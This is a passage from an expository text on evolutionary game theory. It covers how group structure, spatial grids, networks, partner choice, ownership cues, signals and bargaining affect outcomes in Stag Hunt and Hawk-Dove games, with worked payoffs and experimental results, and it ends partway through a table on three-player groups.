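These figures assume that offspring copy one parent exactly, as clones do. Sexual inheritance complicates the shares, but Bergstrom shows that Grafen's weighting still determines whether a rare dominant gene can invade a population of siblings who all behave alike.

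### Groups that break up and mix

Assortment can also arise among founders who are strangers. In Maynard Smith's 1964 model, mice colonise haystacks in autumn, breed there over the winter and scatter in spring. Skyrms works through a simple version in which two mice chosen at random colonise each haystack and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (2, 0, 3, 1), counted in offspring. Two cooperators leave four mice after one generation and eight after two. A cooperator paired with a defector leaves none, and the defector's three offspring then just replace themselves. Each haystack therefore holds only one type from the first generation of offspring on.

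If the haystacks last one generation, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they last two, the founders' payoffs are (4, 0, 3, 1), a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 1/2. A third generation raises the 4 to 8 and lowers the threshold to 1/6. Group life can thus turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as repeated meetings between two players can.

Animals that stay near their relatives also compete with them for food and space, and *r* does not account for this competition. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, combine relatedness and local competition in one number, κ, which runs from −1 to 1. In their model, each animal's probability of hunting stag evolves through small mutations, selection and chance, and they work out which outcome is stochastically stable in a very large population. A higher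 κ favours the payoff-dominant outcome, even when that outcome is not risk-dominant. With the running payoffs added to a baseline fitness of 1, their formula gives all-hare as the lasting outcome when κ is below about 0.29 and all-stag when it is above. This threshold differs from κ = 0.2, where the basins are equal in size, because the strength of selection within each basin also matters.

The value of κ depends on the life cycle. Suppose there are many groups, one adult dies at a time, and a tenth of the young migrate. Then κ is 0.31 in groups of two and only 0.08 in groups of ten. If all adults die and are replaced together, κ is practically zero, because competition between relatives cancels the benefit of playing with them. It is much higher when groups split and displace other groups, at about one half if they split as often as individuals migrate. Where local competition is so intense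 that κ approaches −1, large groups can end up with a stable mixture of the two strategies, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

### Stag hunters on a grid

On a grid, players interact only with their neighbours, so players using a strategy that spreads locally soon have neighbours who use it too. Whether this helps stag hunters depends on how players revise their strategies. Skyrms (2003), in *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, treats Ellison's ring, where hare hunting spreads quickly, as unfavourable to stag hunting and the grid as favourable.

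If everyone on a grid plays with their eight neighbours and a straight boundary separates stag hunters from hare hunters, a stag hunter on the boundary has five stag-hunting neighbours and earns 3.125 on average. A stag hunter further back earns 5, and every hare hunter earns 3.

If players copy their most successful neighbour, the hare hunters on the boundary see a stag hunter earning 3.125 and switch, so stag hunting advances by one row each round. If players choose the best reply, they hunt stag only when at least five neighbours do. The hare hunters on the boundary have three such neighbours and the stag hunters have five, so nobody switches. Under the same rule, a rectangular block of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks until none are left. Its corner hunters have only three stag-hunting neighbours and switch to hare, which leaves the next in the row with four, so they switch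 too. A best reply depends on what a player's neighbours are doing now, whereas imitation also depends on how well those neighbours do among their own neighbours. Ille (2011), in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, likewise finds that imitating the most successful player often leads to the payoff-dominant outcome even when that outcome is riskier.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, point out that under this kind of imitation an initial three-by-two block of stag hunters can be enough to take over the whole grid. This is enough with the running payoffs because the two middle hunters each have five stag-hunting neighbours. If a random 20% of players start as stag hunters, a grid of 10,000 contains 1.3 such blocks on average and a grid of a million contains 128. The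 starting share therefore hardly matters in a large population.

Raising the value of a hare to 3.5 stops stag hunting from spreading, because the stag hunters on the boundary still average 3.125. Skyrms describes a remedy that Eshel, Sansone and Shaked proposed in 1999, letting players observe a wider area than the one they play in. If players can see two rows away and copy the strategy with the higher average payoff, the hare hunters on the boundary see stag hunters averaging 4.06 and switch.

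The opposite arrangement, with wide interaction and narrow imitation, favours spite. Skyrms's example of a spiteful type that benefits from clustering is a strain of *E. coli* that makes a poison to which it is immune. Making the poison reduces the strain's fitness. A few of these bacteria in a stirred beaker do too little damage to make up for that loss, but a clump of them in a petri dish can take over.

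Roca and colleagues also simulated a rule under which a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff advantage. In a well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so any different result on a grid is due to the grid. In one Stag Hunt with a threshold of 65%, cooperators started as 50% of the players, placed at random on a grid where each player had eight neighbours. They died out where they were sparse, then spread from the remaining clusters until they filled the grid. Cooperation can still fail under this rule if the starting share is lower.

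The benefit depends on triangles, meaning neighbours who are also each other's neighbours. A square grid with four neighbours per player has no triangles, and it gave almost the same results as a random network with four links per player. Grids with six or eight neighbours have many triangles and helped stag hunters much more. Roca and colleagues explain that triangles preserve the dense patches that a random start happens to contain. A patch whose share of cooperators is above the interior rest point grows in a Stag Hunt, but in a Hawk-Dove game hawks do better than doves there.

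### The dispute over hawks and doves

Killingback and Doebeli (1996) reported that a lattice leaves more doves than a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, still summarise the literature game by game, with lattices typically helping cooperation in Hawk-Dove and having mixed effects in snowdrift. But the two games are the same once a constant is added to the payoffs, and on a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours, adding that constant does not change how players' payoffs compare, so the different results had to come from something other than the choice of game.

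Hauert and Doebeli varied the temptation T from 1 to 2 with S = 2 − T. Every Hawk-Dove game with V < C lies on this line, at T = 1 + V/C. They attributed their result to the payoffs of the snowdrift game, which hinder the growth of the compact clusters that protect cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Roca and colleagues pointed out that this explanation requires cluster growth to change suddenly at the border between the two games, even though the well-mixed population ends in or very near full defection on both sides of it.

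The earlier studies also differed in their rule for revising strategies. Killingback and Doebeli's players copied their best neighbour, as did those in Nowak and May's well-known 1992 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice. Hauert and Doebeli's players used the cautious rule. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, with 10,000 players, eight neighbours each and an even split at the start:

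| Rule for revising | Lattice adds doves when | Effect at V/C = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour | V/C is below about 0.7 | more than 60% doves |
| Copy a random neighbour in proportion to its advantage | V/C is below about 0.15 | fewer than 60% doves |

A single hawk among doves shows how the rule can matter. It earns 4 a contest, while the doves beside it average 1.75. If everyone copies the best neighbour at once, all eight doves become hawks, and the nine hawks now mostly fight each other. The best-placed hawks, at the corners, average 1.375. Each of the outer eight has a dove neighbour that earns more, so they all turn back, while the one in the centre has only hawk neighbours and stays a hawk. The population alternates for ever between one hawk and nine. Under the cautious rule, perhaps one dove converts at first. Two adjacent hawks still average 3.125, far more than any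 dove, and hawks keep spreading before they crowd each other.

This exact alternation requires everyone to revise at once. Roca and colleagues found that simultaneous revision seldom affects the final level of cooperation, and that most exceptions are in snowdrift games with a high temptation. Their account of the dispute is convincing because they changed one thing at a time. It implies that whether space helps doves has no general answer, because it depends on how behaviour spreads among the animals.

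Sysi-Aho and colleagues found in 2005 that when animals play best replies, a lattice raises the share of doves at some values of T and lowers it at others, and the share changes in steps. The steps arise because each animal has eight neighbours, and the number of hawks among them is always a whole number. At any V/C between 3/8 and 1/2, for instance, an animal plays hawk when it has three or fewer hawkish neighbours. Roca and colleagues found that best replies largely remove the effect of structure across many networks. The main exception is the Stag Hunt on a regular lattice, where cooperation gains if it starts below one half and loses if it starts above.

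When selection is weak, even the contrast between the two games can vanish. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a payoff correction that converts a game on a random network, where every player has the same number of links, into an equivalent well-mixed game. With four links per player and a rule that compares two neighbours at a time, the network hinders stag hunters, raising the Stag Hunt threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, but helps doves, raising their share from 60% to 70%. Two other rules help both, lowering the threshold to 0.53 and 0.46 and raising the share of doves to 93% and 100%.

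### Players with many connections

On a grid everyone has the same number of neighbours, but in many social networks a few people have far more than the rest. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts showed in 2006 that such hubs can greatly increase cooperation, above all in the snowdrift game. Roca and colleagues reproduced the effect by comparing networks with an average of eight links per player. Cooperation in snowdrift games rose under several imitation rules as the number of links per player became more unequal.

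A player's payoffs add up over all its games, so a hub can earn a lot with either strategy. In the snowdrift version of the running example, with payoffs (5, 3, 7, 0), a hub with 50 neighbours that shovels earns between 150 and 250. A neighbour with four links earns at most 28 and is likely to copy the hub, which then earns more. A hub that never shovels may earn 350 at first, but as its neighbours copy it, its payoff falls towards zero and it becomes likely to copy someone else.

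This mechanism works only if a cooperator gains from every link, including links to defectors. In the original Hawk-Dove table, a dove gains nothing from a hawk. Adding 3 to every payoff gives the dove a gain, but it also raises the total for a player with 50 links by 150 and the total for a player with four links by only 12. The Hawk-Dove and snowdrift payoffs are therefore not equivalent when players have different numbers of links. Hubs had less effect in the Stag Hunt, and they reduced cooperation there when players copied their best neighbour.

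A player at the hub of a network can still help stag hunters if he rarely revises his strategy. Skyrms imagines a Huntsman who plays with everyone, while the others play only with him. They choose the best reply to his last move, and he revises much less often than they do. One chance switch by the Huntsman is then enough to convert the whole group in either direction, and in the long run the group hunts stag about half the time. On the ring, the same payoffs would keep the group hunting hare nearly all the time.

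### When players can also look after themselves

Someone who won't contribute to a flood barrier may hope that others will build it, or may raise their own house instead. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) puts both kinds of non-cooperator into one game. Two cooperators each pay 1 for a benefit worth 1.9, and a lone cooperator pays 2. A free-rider pays nothing and gets the benefit only from a cooperator. A self-reliant player pays an intermediate amount and gets the benefit whatever the partner does. Cooperators and free-riders play a Prisoner's Dilemma, while cooperators and self-reliant players play a Stag Hunt. If self-reliance costs 1.4, the Stag Hunt's threshold is the familiar 0.6.

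In a well-mixed population, universal self-reliance is the only stable outcome. Takesue placed 14,400 players on a square grid with four neighbours each. When self-reliance reduced a player's payoff only slightly, it took over. When it reduced the payoff more, the three strategies replaced one another in a cycle, with free-riders displacing cooperators, self-reliant players displacing free-riders, and clusters of cooperators displacing self-reliant players. Cooperation peaked at 23%.

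A version with freely adjustable payoffs sometimes reached full cooperation, because self-reliant players eliminated the free-riders and left the cooperators in a Stag Hunt that they could win by clustering. A mutation rate of one in 100 million was often enough to destroy this cooperation, since a free-rider who appears inside a cluster of cooperators has no self-reliant neighbours to contain it. The clusters on which stag hunters depend are therefore much less secure when free-riding is possible.

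### Choosing partners

Skyrms and Pemantle (2004), in *Learning to Network*, hold strategies fixed and let players learn whom to visit, whereas neighbours on a grid cannot change partners. Each day, everyone in a small group visits one other member, who always accepts. A player chooses whom to visit with probability proportional to the weight it gives each member, and all weights start at 1. After each meeting, the visitor and the host each add their own payoff to their weight for the other. Two stag hunters earn 1 each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 0.75.

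Take five hunters of each kind. A stag hunter never earns anything with a hare hunter, so those five weights stay at 1 while the others grow. After *n* successful hunts, its chance of visiting a hare hunter is

5/(9 + n),

which is 56% at the start, 26% after ten successes and below 5% after a hundred. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that in the long run stag hunters visit only stag hunters.

Hare hunters also end up together, although they get the same payoff with any partner. Once stag hunters stop visiting them, only other hare hunters do, and each visit makes the host more likely to visit back. Players in the model don't recognise types or plan to avoid them. Even when every meeting gives everyone the same payoff, simulated players soon develop favourite partners, so random mixing is unusual in a group that learns.

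Forgetting makes stag hunters avoid hare hunters sooner, but it can also leave hare hunters stuck visiting stag hunters. In a version with hunts of three, six stag hunters and six hare hunters lost half of every accumulated weight each period. Within 50 periods, a stag hunter's chance of visiting a hare hunter was below half a percent in all 1,000 trials. But in 384 trials, at least one hare hunter was still visiting a stag hunter after 10,000 periods, having forgotten everyone else. This never happened when the loss was 10% per period.

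Players may also change strategies. In the group of ten, hare hunters earn more on average at first. If they go on visiting at random, the stag hunters catch up after about six successful hunts each, which takes five or six days. Players who copy whoever is doing best on the first day will therefore probably spread hare hunting, while those who wait a month will find the stag hunters well ahead. Skyrms reports the same pattern from simulations. When partners change quickly and strategies change slowly, imitation turns hare hunters into stag hunters. When partners hardly change, hare hunting usually wins. At intermediate speeds either strategy can take over, depending partly on luck in the early rounds.

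Imitation is again essential. If partners change quickly but players choose the best reply to the last strategy they met instead of imitating others, a hare hunter who meets only hare hunters has no reason to change. The group then splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never interact with each other.

This kind of sorting suits the Stag Hunt because hare hunters gain nothing from meeting stag hunters. Hawks do gain from meeting doves, so under the same visiting rule both hawks and doves would learn to visit doves. Doves could keep hawks away only if they could refuse visitors.

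## Acting on cues and signals

Hawks and doves treat every opponent the same way, and the first stag hunters can't tell which other players will hunt stag. Both games change when players can act on cues or signals. In the Hawk-Dove game, a visible difference between opponents can replace the stable mixture of hawks and doves with a convention about who gives way. In the Stag Hunt, a signal can let rare stag hunters spread without first reaching a threshold share of the population.

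### Owners and intruders

Suppose that two animals meet over a territory that one of them already holds. An animal can then play hawk when it is the owner and dove when it is the intruder, a strategy that Maynard Smith called Bourgeois. If every animal is the owner in half of its contests, the average payoffs to the row player are these:

| | Against dove | Against hawk | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
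| **Dove** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hawk** | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | 3 | −1.5 | 2 |

In a population of Bourgeois animals, a dove earns 1 and a hawk earns 0.5, while the Bourgeois animals earn 2, so Bourgeois is an ESS. It can also invade the mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves. The first Bourgeois animal there earns 1.2, the same as everyone else. But Bourgeois animals earn 2 against each other, while the hawks and doves average only 0.8 against them. If 1% of the population plays Bourgeois, those animals earn 0.012 more than the average hawk or dove, and this advantage grows as the strategy spreads.

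The average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2, as high as in a population of doves, because nobody gets hurt. Each animal now plays hawk in half of its contests, more often than in the mixture, but never against another hawk. This requires the two animals to agree on which of them is the owner, but owners don't have to be stronger or value the territory more.

Selten proved in 1980 that a mixed strategy cannot be an ESS in any such contest where the two opponents always have different roles and each knows its own. At an ESS, an animal always does the same thing in a given role.

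To see why, suppose a population ignores ownership and plays hawk 40% of the time. A mutant always plays hawk as an owner but behaves like the residents as an intruder. Against residents, it earns 1.2, the same as they do. Without roles, the mixture is stable because hawkish mutants do worse against each other than residents do against them. With roles, an owner never meets another owner. A mutant owner meets a mutant intruder that still plays hawk only 40% of the time, so the mutants do no worse than residents and can drift in. As they become more common, intruders face owners who play hawk more than 40% of the time. Intruders then do better by playing dove, and the population moves towards Bourgeois.

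### Why do intruders so rarely win?

The opposite convention, in which owners give way and intruders play hawk, has the same payoffs against hawks, doves and itself, so it is also an ESS. When the two conventions meet, both animals play hawk in half of the contests and both play dove in the other half, so each gets an average payoff of −0.5. The convention that more than half of the population follows therefore takes over, as in a Stag Hunt with a threshold of one half.

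Yet biologists have found very few animals that follow the opposite convention. The usual example is a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which J. Wesley Burgess described in 1976. When a spider driven from its hiding place enters another's, the occupant runs off instead of fighting. It then looks for a new hiding place and may displace a third spider.

Respect for owners is much more common. Hans Kummer and colleagues reported in 1974 that a male hamadryas baboon who had watched another male with a female did not challenge him for her. When the experimenters reversed the two males' roles, using a different female, the former owner held back, so a difference in strength can't explain both results.

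The evidence from butterflies is less clear. In 1978 Nick Davies reported that male speckled wood butterflies occupying a patch of sunlight always beat intruders, usually within seconds. If he removed the resident and another male moved in, the newcomer won when the first male returned. Contests lasted far longer when Davies arranged for both males to behave as residents. These results fit a pure convention, but Stutt and Willmer argued in 1998 that residents win because the sun has warmed them, which helps them fly.

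Real advantages of this kind could explain why owners usually win. Suppose a territory is worth 6 to its owner, who knows where the food is, and 4 to an intruder. Each animal now averages 3 when two Bourgeois animals meet, 2 when two followers of the opposite convention meet, and 0 in a mixed pair, so Bourgeois takes over whenever its starting share is above 40%. The opposite convention also reduces the value of winning, because the winner becomes the owner and must give way to the next intruder.

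### Two populations that meet only each other

Buyers who bargain only with sellers also have distinct roles, but here each person keeps the same role. Let h₁ and h₂ be the shares of hawks in two such populations. Whether hawks do well in one population depends on how many there are in the other:

h₁' = h₁(1 − h₁)(2 − 5h₂)

h₂' = h₂(1 − h₂)(2 − 5h₁).

Both populations are at rest when each has 40% hawks, but this point is no longer stable. It is a saddle, meaning that it is stable in one direction and unstable in another. If both populations start at 42%, hawks do worse than doves in both and the shares return to 40%, with the gap halving every 0.58 time units, as in a single population. If one starts at 41% and the other at 39%, hawks do better than doves in the first and worse in the second. The difference between the two shares doubles about every 0.58 time units at first, and eventually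 the first population is all hawk and the second all dove.

Relabelling the strategies in one population shows why. Let "A" mean hawk in the first population and dove in the second, and let "B" mean the reverse. Two players who both choose A, or both choose B, are at one of the two pure equilibria, so each side now does best by matching the other. If *y* is the share of doves in the second population, the first equation becomes

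h₁' = h₁(1 − h₁)(5y − 3),

which has the same bracket as the running Stag Hunt. The two sides disagree about which equilibrium is better, though, since the hawks get 4 and the doves get 0.

The threshold of the Stag Hunt also becomes a saddle when two populations meet only each other. Both populations can then reach all-stag if one starts with 90% stag hunters and the other with 25%, even though their average is below the 60% threshold. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated the basins of attraction for a Stag Hunt with a threshold of two thirds. All-hare attracts 73.6% of the possible pairs of starting shares, compared with 66.7% of starting shares in a single population. In the running example, all-hare's basin grows from 60% with one population to about 64% with two.

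### Separating hawks from doves in the laboratory

The theory predicts that the same people, playing for the same payoffs, will settle into a mixture of hawks and doves when matched within one population. When they are matched across two populations, one should become all hawks and the other all doves. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested this in eight sessions, nearly all with 12 students. The prize was worth 12, an injury subtracted 18, and the experimenters added 3 to every payoff. A single population should therefore settle at two thirds hawks. With two populations, the hawks should end up earning 15 and the doves 3.

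Each session had twenty periods of two minutes. The students could switch strategy at any moment and saw their payoffs change immediately. Each student played against everyone else in half of the periods and only against the six students in the other group in the rest. The experimenters switched arrangements midway through the session without telling anyone.

When everyone played everyone, the share of hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. At the end of a period, the share differed between the two groups by 23 percentage points, close to the 21 that chance alone should produce in groups of this size. When the students played only against the other group, the final gap was 60 points and still growing. Separation made the outcome less equal but raised total earnings from 55% to 77% of the maximum, because hawks met each other less often.

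The split was incomplete partly because doves had less to lose from choosing the wrong strategy than hawks did. The share of hawks also jumped in both groups at the start of a period, even after several periods of separation. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the students were carrying on a vendetta over which group would have to give way. Conventions often survived the disruption at the start of each period, when the computer gave everyone a random strategy. If these strategies happened to favour the previous convention, the groups returned to it about 90% of the time. If they favoured the opposite convention, the groups were about equally likely to end up at either.

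Continuous play probably mattered. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, people played each game for only 10 to 16 rounds. Two populations stayed near the mixed point in 81% of cases and came close to a pure convention in only 14%.

In many conflicts, individuals meet both their own group and another. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, let a share *g* of each player's payoff come from the other group and the rest from the player's own. Near the mixed point, with the running payoffs, the difference between the two groups then changes at a rate of

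1.2(2g − 1)

times its size. It shrinks when *g* is below one half and grows when *g* is above one half. The mixture is therefore stable as long as players interact mainly with their own group.

Complete separation requires *g* to exceed the larger of *V*/*C* and 1 − *V*/*C*, which is 0.6 when *V* = 4 and *C* = 10. When *g* is between 0.5 and 0.6, one group becomes all dove while the other keeps a mixture. At *g* = 0.55, the mixed group is 89% hawks.

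Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of *g* with 144 people, in sessions of two groups of 12. They used the same payoffs as Oprea and colleagues but with 210-second periods. With these payoffs, complete separation should begin at g = 2/3. The last column gives the difference between the groups' shares of hawks in the final minute.

| Share of payoff from the other group | Predicted shares of hawks | Observed difference |
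|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 67% and 67% | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 100% and 17% | 31, 37 and 65 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100% and 0% | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | 93 points on average |

The change from mixing to separation occurred roughly where the theory predicted, but the transition varied between sessions. People also played hawk less than predicted when the mixture was stable. When the groups interacted only with each other, the hawkish group was more than 99% hawk in five of the six sessions, while several dovish groups still had almost 20% hawks. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of the dovish group were trying to overturn a convention that left them with the lowest payoff.

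*Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) showed that random errors in best replies should also produce both deviations: too few hawks in the mixture and incomplete separation elsewhere. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later tested the theory in an experiment with 48 variants of coupled games and again largely confirmed it, with some systematic deviations.

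### When players judge by a few past payoffs

Participants in these experiments could see each strategy's average payoff, but a person selling a house has much less information. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) argue that people with so little information may not settle on a convention in which one side always gives way. In one of their models, newcomers look at a few past payoffs from playing hawk and an equal number from playing dove, then permanently adopt the strategy with the higher average.

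With the running payoffs, samples of two are enough to make separation unstable. Suppose that nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves. Most new sellers see that playing hawk led to a fight both times, so they choose dove. But if one of the two opponents was a rare dovish buyer, the hawk payoffs were 4 and −3, which average 0.5. This is better than the 0 from playing dove, so the new seller becomes a hawk. Similarly, if a new buyer sees that one of the two sampled hawks met a hawkish seller, playing hawk averages 0.5. This is worse than the 2 from playing dove, so the new buyer becomes a dove.

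A sample of two is almost twice as likely to include a rare opponent as a sample of one. If 1% of buyers are doves, about 2% of new sellers become hawks. If 1% of sellers are hawks, about 2% of new buyers become doves. Both rare types therefore become more common, and each population settles at about 42% hawks. This is close to the mixture in a single population, but it is now stable with two populations.

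With samples of three, however, the separation survives. A new seller who gets one lucky hawk payoff in three averages −0.67, which is worse than 0, so almost no sellers become hawks. More generally, Arigapudi and colleagues find that populations leave the pure conventions when enough people use small samples, the average sample is not too small, and V/C is not too close to one half. They propose an experiment in which people see only their own opponent's behaviour, and they expect it to produce, for some payoffs, a mixture instead of the separation that Oprea and colleagues found.

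### The secret handshake

A single stag hunter among hare hunters goes hungry because it hunts stag with everyone. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a mutant that avoids this by using a signal, or "secret handshake". With the running payoffs, it works as follows:

1. Everyone hunts hare and earns 3. A mutant appears with a new signal that takes no effort to make.
2. The mutant hunts hare with partners who don't signal, so it also earns 3 and selection doesn't remove it.
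3. When two mutants meet, they recognise the signal, hunt stag together and earn 5 each.
4. If mutants make up a share *s* of the population, they average 3 + 2s, which is always more than 3. They spread until everyone hunts stag.

The threshold disappears because the mutants never hunt stag with a hare hunter. Unlike the players who learn whom to visit, they still meet partners at random, but they use the signal to identify which partners to trust. Their advantage is very small at first. Under the replicator equation, they take about 51 time units to grow from 1% to half of the population, and then less than three to reach 99%. What happens to the first few mutants therefore depends on chance. In a population of 20 with w = 0.01, a single mutant has about a 5.3% chance of taking over, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant and 4.4% for an ordinary stag hunter.

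Hare hunters could copy the signal. A copier gains nothing in the running game, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, but a mutant that trusts a copier earns 0 instead of 3. The mutants therefore do better than hare hunters only if more than 60% of those who signal hunt stag with each other. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies only among those who signal. The first stag hunters need a new signal, because one that many hare hunters already make by accident is useless to them.

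Once the mutants are common, copying their signal is a disadvantage, because the copier earns 3 and the mutants earn 5 from each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a copier would earn more than the players it deceived, and the signal would soon be worthless. But if a hare hunter does better when its partner hunts stag, as in the stricter definition of the Stag Hunt, copying brings a small benefit while honest signallers are rare, so it can spread before they become common enough to succeed.

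*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2014) models a population in which both preferences and the ability to deceive others about them evolve. The stable outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice are essentially the efficient Nash equilibria, and everyone in them is equally good at deceiving. In a Stag Hunt, the efficient equilibrium is for everyone to hunt stag.

### Signals that lose their meaning

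Signals can help even if they have no agreed meaning at first and end up meaning nothing. In 2002, Skyrms reported simulations of a Stag Hunt in which every player sends one of two signals and may respond differently to each. With signals, the population reached all-stag from many more starting mixtures, although at all-stag everyone hunts stag whatever signal they see.

Chance differences in the starting population can make this possible. Suppose that half the players send signal A and half send signal B. Those who send A hunt stag with a particular player 65% of the time, and those who send B do so 45% of the time. On average, 55% of this player's partners hunt stag, so if it ignored the signals, it would earn 2.75 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. If it hunts stag with those who send A and hare with those who send B, it averages 3.125. Stag hunting can then spread from these meetings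 to the rest. Once everyone hunts stag, nobody gains by paying attention to the signals, so the signals can drift.

Skyrms also found stable mixtures in which signals keep their meaning. In one of these, two equally common types send different signals, and each hunts stag only with the other. With the running payoffs, everyone averages 4. If one type becomes rarer, its members meet the other type more often and earn more, so its share grows again, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

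### When hunters must learn to hunt together

Most models of the Stag Hunt let one mutation turn a hare hunter into a competent stag hunter. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (Bernard, André and Bredeche, 2016) simulated robots that had to find and reach a stag together. A neural network controlled each robot's wheels, and mutations changed the network's connection strengths. A stag was worth 500 to each hunter and a hare 50, so the threshold was 0.1.

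Each population started as 20 hare hunters. When a single gene determined what to hunt, stag hunting took over in all 30 runs, because only about three stag hunters had to arise by chance at the same time. With the robots, stag hunting appeared in one run, where it made up less than 30% of successful hunts. A robot needed several mutations to both change its target and stay with its partner. Pairing each robot with a clone of itself led to mostly cooperative hunting in only six of 30 runs.

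Four years later, the same researchers found that coordination could remove the barrier if coordination had already evolved for another reason (Bernard, Bredeche and André, 2020, *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*). The less valuable prey was now a boar, which, like a stag, took two hunters to catch. A boar was worth 125 to each hunter and a stag 250, and a robot that hunted either alone got nothing. A boar hunter therefore already had a reason to follow its partner, unlike a hare hunter.

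The researchers first let populations become expert at hunting boar. They then made stags valuable and ran evolution for another 6,000 generations, using a selection method that limited the effect of chance:

| Setting | How partners coordinated | Runs that switched to stag |
|---|---|---|
| One boar and one stag | Each went to the only boar | 0 of 30 |
| Nine boars and nine stags | Circled each other to stay together | 12 of 30 |
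| Nine of each, with two networks per robot | One led and the other followed | 22 of 30 |

The robots had to choose the same boar out of nine, so they evolved ways of staying together. As a result, when a mutant headed for a stag, its partner went too, and a mutation in one robot changed the behaviour of both.

Leading and following also made a partial shift toward stag useful. When the researchers generated 100,000 random mutants of an expert boar hunter, none always chose stag, and only 192 chose it more than 1% of the time. If two robots each choose stag with probability *P* and cannot coordinate, they go to different prey with probability 2P(1 − P). With a leader and a follower, they always end up at the same prey, so any increase in the leader's preference for stag raises the payoff.

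These results support a route to stag hunting through earlier forms of cooperation. They don't show that solitary hare hunters would find that route, and the 2016 simulations suggest that they seldom would. Signalling may face the same difficulty, because a signal is useful only if others already respond to it. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the genetic code and human language both arose by passing through "bottlenecks" near saddle points, where signalling and cooperation had to develop together. Their term covers more than the range below the Stag Hunt's threshold.

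### Dividing the catch

The Stag Hunt normally assumes that successful hunters share the stag equally. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, makes them bargain over it. Two players who both hunt stag each demand one third, one half or two thirds of the catch. If the demands add up to more than the whole stag, neither gets anything. With a stag worth 10 and a hare worth 3, the row player's payoffs are these:

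| | Demands 1/3 | Demands 1/2 | Demands 2/3 | Hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demands 1/3** | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| **Demands 1/2** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Demands 2/3** | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A population in which everyone hunts hare is stable, and so is one in which everyone hunts stag and demands half. A third stable outcome is a mixture in which half the hunters demand one third of the stag and the others demand two thirds. These two demands form a Hawk-Dove game, since a greedy hunter does well against a modest one but two greedy hunters get nothing. Each type gets an average payoff of 3.33, only slightly more than it would get from a hare.

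If a hare is worth more than a third of the catch, this unequal mixture is no longer stable, because its members do better by hunting hare. Here, raising the value of a hare from 3 to 3.5 destabilizes the mixture but leaves equal division stable. In the bargaining game without the hunt, about 72% of starting mixtures lead to equal division. In Wagner's simulations of the combined game, equal sharing was more common than this among populations that ended up hunting stag, at every hare value he tried.

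The option to bargain can also make stag hunting more likely. When a hare was worth little compared with the catch, more starting mixtures led to stag hunting in the combined game than in the ordinary Stag Hunt. The size of the effect depends on whether hare hunters count as one strategy or several. Wagner's main version treats them as one, but they could differ in what they would demand if they caught a stag. Including these differences narrowed the range of payoffs over which bargaining helped stag hunting, though it still made equal division more likely.

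## Groups of more than two players

In Etosha National Park in Namibia, two lionesses drive a herd from the sides towards one or two others that lie in wait. This takes at least three lionesses and works even better with four. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) treats such hunts as Stag Hunts with more than two players. If a hunt can succeed without everyone's help, an animal may do best by staying out and still eating. Two stag hunters never face this temptation, because catching the stag takes both of them.

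### Three in a boat

In their model, groups of N players form at random from a very large population. (N is now the size of a group, not of the population.) Each cooperator contributes a fixed amount, set here at 1. If at least M members cooperate, their contributions are multiplied by F and shared equally among all N members, so each member receives kF/N when k members cooperate. If fewer than M cooperate, the contributions are lost.

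The Stag Hunt used as the running example is the smallest case, with N = M = 2. When both players hunt stag, each gives up a hare worth 3 and receives a share worth 5, so F = 5/3.

Suppose that *j* of a player's N − 1 partners cooperate. By joining them, the player pays 1 and receives in return:

- nothing if *j* is below M − 1, because the group still fails;
- MF/N if *j* is exactly M − 1, because the whole benefit depends on this one contribution;
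- F/N if *j* is M or more, which is the player's own share of what it adds.

Averaged over random groups, the cooperators' advantage is therefore

**f_C − f_D = (F/N)[P(j ≥ M) + M × P(j = M − 1)] − 1,**

where P is the probability of drawing that many cooperators as partners.

The simplest case that differs from both two-player games has three people in a boat that needs two rowers. With F = 2.5 the payoffs are these:

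| Partners who row | Rower earns | Idler earns | Advantage of rowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
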